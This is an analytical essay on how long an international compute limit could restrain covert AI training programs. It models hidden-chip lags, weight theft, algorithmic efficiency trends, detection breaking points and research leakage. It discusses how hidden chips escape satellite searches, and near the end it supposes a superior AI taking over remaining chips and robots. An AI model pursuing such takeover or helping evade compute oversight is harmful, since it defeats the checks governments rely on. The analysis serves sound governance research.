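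A covert program of 500,000 H100e would plausibly be one to three and a half years of normal progress behind the legal frontier. The low figure applies if the program competes with a single leading developer and gets as much help as the most successful followers do now, and the high figure applies if it faces the combined resources of all legal developers while using methods about two years out of date. Both figures exclude any breakthrough that the program makes alone. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that better methods could make up for even a tenfold gap in computing, but does not rule it out.

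### Starting with the best weights

All these lags apply to a model trained from scratch, but a covert program may not need to train one. A government could keep a copy of a model that one of its companies trained legally before the agreement. It could also steal one, since copying the weights is trivial for someone with unrestricted access, as AI Frontiers points out.

Lohn (2026) told a commission advising Congress on China that the country's reasons for stealing AI used to be limited but are growing. The best models now give an advantage in hacking. Anthropic had not let outsiders test its Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Thieves might also want training methods and the unwritten knowledge of the people who use them.

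Even without theft, a covert program could start with an open-weight model. By Raschka's measure, a program that did so in December 2026 would have started three months behind the best public models, whether it had a hundred chips or a million. The size limit therefore has little effect on where a covert program starts and mainly affects how fast it can improve from there.

Frontier weights are especially valuable to a small program because it could not produce them itself. If it had 1/200 of the legal developers' computing power and methods improved threefold each year, it would take almost five years before the program could train an equally good model from scratch.

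Having the weights also lets the program use the model immediately. On the same assumptions as for synthetic data, 10,000 H100e could run about 100,000 copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens per second. Legal developers with 100 million H100e could run a billion. If the model is good enough to do AI research, even 100,000 copies would amount to a large research staff, though running their experiments would leave fewer chips for the copies themselves. A covert program could start with more capable weights if the agreement began later.

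It is less clear how much a small program could improve a frontier model. Suppose the model took 4 × 10^28 FLOP to train, the output of 10 million H100e over four months. A covert program with 500,000 H100e could add 5% to that compute in the same time. If extra training with the old methods were as effective as the original training, the gain would equal about eight days of normal progress.

Well-chosen extra training can do far better than that. Reasoning gave a much bigger boost than most innovations, and in its guess for o1, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built the model on an existing one with relatively little additional computing. A covert program that found a similar improvement could make a large advance with few chips. Such discoveries are rare, and when OpenAI made this one it had far more computing than a covert program would.

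Under a full halt, a program that starts with the best weights moves ahead of the legal frontier as soon as it makes any progress, though its lead might be trivial for the first few months. A program that starts with an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier has to catch up first.

Under a managed slowdown, legal developers start from the same weights as the covert program but have 200 times the computing power. Whether the covert program can outpace them depends on how much research speed depends on chips, which nobody has measured well. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, the covert program would advance about a fourteenth as fast as legal developers could at full speed. It would fall behind if governments held those developers to a fifth of full speed, but would outpace them if the limit were a twentieth.

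If AI progress depends more on ideas than on chips, the covert program is at less of a disadvantage. For example, if the speed of progress rises only with the 0.3 power of computing, the program would advance about a fifth as fast as unrestrained legal developers, and could keep pace with a legal frontier slowed to that rate. A program needs fewer hidden chips to overtake the legal frontier when governments choose a slower pace.

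## How the limit weakens as computing gets cheaper

Detection risk limits a covert program's hardware, power and staff, but training a given model takes less and less of each. A program could keep the same building, power supply and staff for years and still train a better model each year.

### More from each watt, dollar and chip

Computing per watt determines how much a program can do with a given substation and cooling plant. According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 chip of 2020 performs about 0.8 trillion operations per second for each watt, the H100 of 2022 about 1.4 trillion, and the B200 of 2024 about 2.3 trillion. Computing per watt therefore grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building refitted with the newest chips could do ten times as much computing after nine years.

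*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Enough chips to break the loosest proposed ban within a year cost about $2 billion at 2025 prices. If that growth continued for six more years, the same computing power would cost about $175 million, which many more governments and companies could afford.

*From AGI to ASI* uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold. This trend is the hardest to police because better algorithms require no construction or deliveries. A program that can no longer obtain chips gains nothing from better hardware, but it can still run better algorithms on chips it hid years earlier.

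These gains also help developers who obey the rules. If everyone gets three times as much from each chip, the ratio of legal to hidden computing stays the same, and so does the lag. Legal developers have also increased their hardware spending about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Multiplying the three rates in *From AGI to ASI* implies that their effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. With constant yearly spending, a covert program's effective compute would grow only 4.5-fold.

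Cheaper computing can therefore put a given capability within reach of more people while the leaders move further ahead. That may be tolerable under a managed slowdown, if the leaders can use their better AI for defense. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous even if a better model exists. Under a full halt, the legal frontier doesn't move, so the leaders don't gain better AI to use for defense.

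### The dispute over algorithmic progress

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of language models and concluded that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their central estimate is that efficiency doubled every eight months, or increased 2.8-fold each year.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where those gains came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform as well. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, and together they saved only a factor of 7.9. Even including published estimates for changes the researchers didn't test,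 such as better training data, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

Much of the missing progress seems to come from improvements that save proportionally more computing in larger runs. The most important is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to training runs of about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only about 20-fold.

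The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest models had 29 million weights. It also stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. Still, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large computing budgets have gained much more from better algorithms than those with small budgets, which undermines the assumption that everyone benefits equally.

This offers limited reassurance about covert programs, because they are small only in comparison with their legal rivals. One H100e can complete a run of 10^16 FLOP in under half a minute. In four months, ten thousand of them could complete a run about 3,000 times larger than the 2023 budgets in the study. A program of that size would already get the full benefit of the transformer and would miss only improvements that need even larger runs to pay off.

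*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) helps explain why the estimates differ. It reports that the least computing needed to reach a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, has fallen rapidly. But the computing behind the top models rose almost 5,000-fold, while progress in shared methods contributed a factor of only about 7.5. The frontier advanced mainly because developers used more chips, while better methods reduced the computing needed for older abilities. A size limit should therefore hold longer against a program trying to overtake the frontier than against one trying to reach a fixed level of danger.

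Published rates still vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from three to 60 times a year. Some of the variation comes from the choice of baseline. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to a standard transformer.

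### Whether algorithms would keep improving under a halt

A halt on large training runs might also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers limited to small experiments could miss ideas that help only at large scale. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues think limits on computing, including legal limits, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The history of the transformer suggests that this protection is incomplete. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, but by one estimate it was already about 77-fold at the computing levels of 2017, when Google researchers introduced it. A program with 10,000 hidden H100e could run much larger experiments than those researchers did, and might notice an equally important idea.

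A halt would also reduce the number of people looking for improvements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guessed that a ban would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Assuming the pace of progress rises with the square root of effort, yearly improvement would fall from threefold to between 1.1 and 1.4 times. But AI systems that do research could make up for many of the missing people, and Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once such systems exist.

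Without restrictions on research, a compute threshold would lose its value quickly. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

### Two six-year cases

The trends combine in a simple product:

hidden effective compute = number of chips × performance per chip × algorithmic efficiency

Two illustrative cases show how much the result depends on enforcement. In the slow case, governments control all new chips, so the program has to use its original stock. Nine percent of its chips fail each year, and algorithms improve 1.3 times a year. After six years, hidden effective compute has grown by a factor of

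0.91^6 × 1.3^6 = 0.57 × 4.8 = 2.7.

In the fast case, new chips leak to the program, which replaces its old ones while keeping its power use constant. It gets 1.4 times as much computing from each watt every year, slightly more than Nvidia's recent specifications suggest, and algorithms triple in efficiency every year. Hidden effective compute then grows by a factor of

1.4^6 × 3^6 = 7.5 × 729 = about 5,500.

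By the end of the fast case, a 10-megawatt building that started with 10,000 H100e would match 55 million H100e running the original methods. That is more than twice the world's stock at the end of 2025. Inspectors would see the same power use and cooling equipment as before.

The table adds the two mixed cases. It also shows how long, under a full halt, a covert program would take to train a model as good as the best legal one if it started with 1/200 of the legal developers' computing.

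| | Algorithms improve 1.3 times a year | Algorithms improve 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips, 9% fail each year | 2.7 times in six years, 32 years to catch up | 410 times in six years, 5.3 years to catch up |
| New chips leak, power use stays constant | 36 times in six years, 8.8 years to catch up | 5,500 times in six years, 3.7 years to catch up |

Controlling chips adds 23 years to the catch-up time if algorithms improve slowly, but less than two years if they improve fast. Chip controls and research restrictions therefore reinforce each other, and a government that could impose only chip controls would gain much less time than the slow case suggests. The 32-year figure is especially uncertain, because only about 5% of the original chips would still work by then.

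### Where enforcement breaks first

As the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, enforcement methods stop working at different points. Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold at which it stops being effective. They divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring chips in known facilities, preventing unmonitored actors from getting new chips, and finding hidden computing capacity.

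Monitoring and tracking still work fairly well as the threshold falls, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. A camera that can watch a rack in a hall of 100,000 chips can also watch a rack in a hall of 100. If monitoring fails, the operator of a known facility can cut power to the whole site. Costs do rise, because more owners have enough chips to break the rules.

Searches for hidden capacity fail first, because the facilities that are most important to find shrink toward the size at which searches stop working. That size is about 10,000 H100e for a site that nobody tries to conceal.

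Suppose training a dangerous model today takes a year on 100,000 H100e. This table shows how long before 10,000 H100e would be enough, and how long before 10 megawatts would be enough if the developer could also buy chips whose performance per watt grew 1.4 times each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Source of the rate | Until 10,000 H100e are enough | Until 10 megawatts are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
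| 1.3 times | slow case above | 8.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.8 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 60 times | top of the range in Barnett | 7 months | 6 months |

At most of these rates, satellite searches would lose much of their value within a few years. Even if governments control every new chip, any chips that inspectors miss when an agreement begins become more useful every year, while the chance of recognizing the building that holds them stays the same.

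Barnett describes an end point where one consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model and compute-based enforcement is probably infeasible. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today needs about 60,000 H100e for a year. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year, then ten years from now a single H100e could train an equivalent model in a year. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, that point would be 42 years away. Neither projection deserves much confidence, because the evidence on scale suggests that very small runs may never get the full benefit of better algorithms.

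### How long the limit might last

The AI Futures Project expects the limit to hold back covert programs for a long time, but not indefinitely. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a state that hid 1.5% of its computing would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. That is one reason the plan is meant to finish its work within a decade or two. Another is that training might eventually require no more hardware than a university laboratory has, and anyone could then hide enough to do it. In Astral Codex Ten's view, cheap measures could delay that moment, but preventing it might require authoritarian-seeming controls or a general slowdown of the economy.

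One reader of the scenario asked why a covert program should take more than ten years to do what an open race would do in about one. A member of the group replied that progress is driven by computing, and the covert program has very little computing. The previous section's square-root assumption gives a similar estimate, since a program running at about a fourteenth of the speed would need about 14 years to match one year of an open race.

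Whether AI research can accelerate without more chips is an open question. It matters especially to a covert program, because adding chips raises the risk of detection. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In this model, progress accelerates only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough and each doubling of total research more than doubles the work that AI researchers can do with the same chips. Otherwise, each advance adds too little research capacity to sustain the pace, and progress slows.

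The efficiency condition requires at least one doubling, and the estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

In this model, the number of chips affects when progress starts to feed on itself, but not whether it eventually does. A small program could therefore reach the same acceleration as a large one, only later. However, Tadepalli counts only the computing needed to run AI researchers, not the computing they would need for experiments and training. A covert program would be short of computing for both, so its chances of reaching that acceleration are probably worse than in the model.

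The member of the AI Futures Project who put the risk from covert programs at about 20% thinks a breakdown of the deal is the larger danger. Another member says a covert program is much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI has begun to automate its own development, because the program then starts with AI systems that can do much of the research themselves.

### How much legal research would leak

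Under a managed slowdown, some of the legal developers' progress would reach covert programs. One author of the AI Futures Project's plan estimated how much would leak under three different regimes:

- Under total research transparency, companies publish nearly all their algorithms and experiments. Model weights and some data stay inside secure data centers.
- Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a closed site with American and Chinese auditors, who release redacted reports. The researchers periodically go home, and carry ideas with them.
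- Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on site for long periods and can send almost nothing out.

| Regime | Algorithms and data that leak | Model weights that leak | Total progress that reaches covert programs | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
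| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from larger training runs, whose results leak only if somebody steals the weights. Under total transparency, about 38% of progress would leak (half of 67% plus half of 10%). The author's table labels the first column of figures as the share "defended", but the totals are correct only if that column shows the share leaked, and the group lists the same percentages as leaks elsewhere.

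These are rough guesses, and the group says security experts could improve on them. For example, if legal effective compute grows a thousandfold and the percentages apply to that growth on a logarithmic scale, a covert program would get a free gain of about 14 times under total transparency, five times under filtered transparency and 1.6 times under algorithmic security.

The group still prefers total transparency, because it considers badly designed regulation a greater danger than covert programs. With transparency, outside experts could check companies' safety claims, and companies would have less reason to race for algorithms that their rivals could copy at once. To limit the damage from leaks, governments would steer companies toward improving their models with more computing instead of better algorithms, because a cheater can't copy computing.

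Some readers doubted that this would be enough. One worried that researchers free to publish would eventually find a method that made AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory was unlikely to find one. That figure resembles the 88% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer and a better balance of model size and data. But it describes where past gains came from, which doesn't establish how much computing someone needs to find the next one. A third reader pointed out that people could apply newly published techniques to open-weight models they had already downloaded.

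### Ways to slow the decline

Governments can try to preserve the limit by controlling chips, restricting research, lowering thresholds or improving detection. All of these measures have drawbacks, and for most of them the drawbacks grow the longer governments wait.

Stopping chip production would keep a covert program from replacing its hardware, but it would also deprive everyone else of new AI chips. Barnett recommends less drastic steps that governments could take now. They could limit exports of chipmaking equipment to keep production in a few places, and require new chips to report their location to work. They could also encourage small customers to rent computing from large data centers instead of buying chips. Most AI computing is still in a few big facilities, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and a covert program could find enough chips there even if they remain a small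 share of the total.

Restricting research targets the fastest trend, but is harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or weakens verification. They acknowledge that their agreement as a whole would give up some benefits of AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments might keep inspectors out of classified laboratories. The AI Futures Project rejects surveillance of researchers as a defense against leaks. On the other hand, Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can take back an idea once it has spread.

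The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted allows for lowering the compute threshold to keep the rule in line with the danger. But if algorithms tripled in efficiency every year, a ban that started at 10^24 FLOP would have to start at about 10^21 six years later, a tenth of the draft's current monitoring threshold. The limit of 16 H100e outside monitored facilities would fall to 0.02 H100e, less than the graphics card in a good gaming computer. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, the limit would fall only to about three H100e over the same period, which would affect laboratories and small companies but not households.

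The faster algorithms improve, the sooner they cancel out a gain in detection. If inspectors learned to find facilities a tenth the size of those they can find now, that would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at a rate where efficiency triples each year, or almost nine years at a rate of 1.3 times a year. Koopmanschap and Barten call for research on new and combined detection methods, but warn that progress may be harder there than in monitoring and chip tracking.

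Barnett argues that no clear signal will show when it is too late for these measures, because nobody can say in advance how much computing a dangerous model needs. That is a reason to start with the cheap ones early.

### More monitored computing or less

The AI Futures Project wants the world to keep building AI data centers under joint supervision. Extra computing would let legal developers stay far ahead of a cheater and use safer but less efficient methods. Critics inside and outside the group warn that if the agreement collapsed, governments would have far more chips to race with than when it began.

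The group proposes making those chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, each close to the other's territory. Neither country could defend its data centers there, but each could destroy its own before the other seized them. The plan depends on governments accepting an extraordinary arrangement and carrying it out in a crisis.

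More computing also makes verification more demanding. To be sure that no more than 100,000 H100e were missing, inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of a world stock of 20 million. With 200 million they would have to account for 99.95%, and with 2 billion, 99.995%.

One participant in the online debate proposed destroying much of the existing stock of chips, along with the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and dispersing the engineers who know how to rebuild them. New factories would be conspicuous, and a covert program would slowly run out of working chips. Even if it built a superior AI, there would be few other chips or robots for that AI to take over. Another participant guessed that a less drastic variant, which would restrict computing heavily while letting research continue, could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

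An author of the plan replied that dismantling might be as good or better, but that it would make a small hidden stock of chips more valuable. A covert program with 100,000 chips gains little advantage when legal developers have hundreds of millions, but it could dominate if legal developers have almost none. By 2040, the program might have improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and be within a few years of automating AI research.

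This argument depends heavily on how long the chips last. If 9% failed each year, 39% would still work after ten years, and the program's effective compute would have grown 4- to 39-fold despite the losses. The participant who proposed dismantling thought most chips would break after about five years of use, in which case the program might run out of hardware before its algorithms were good enough.
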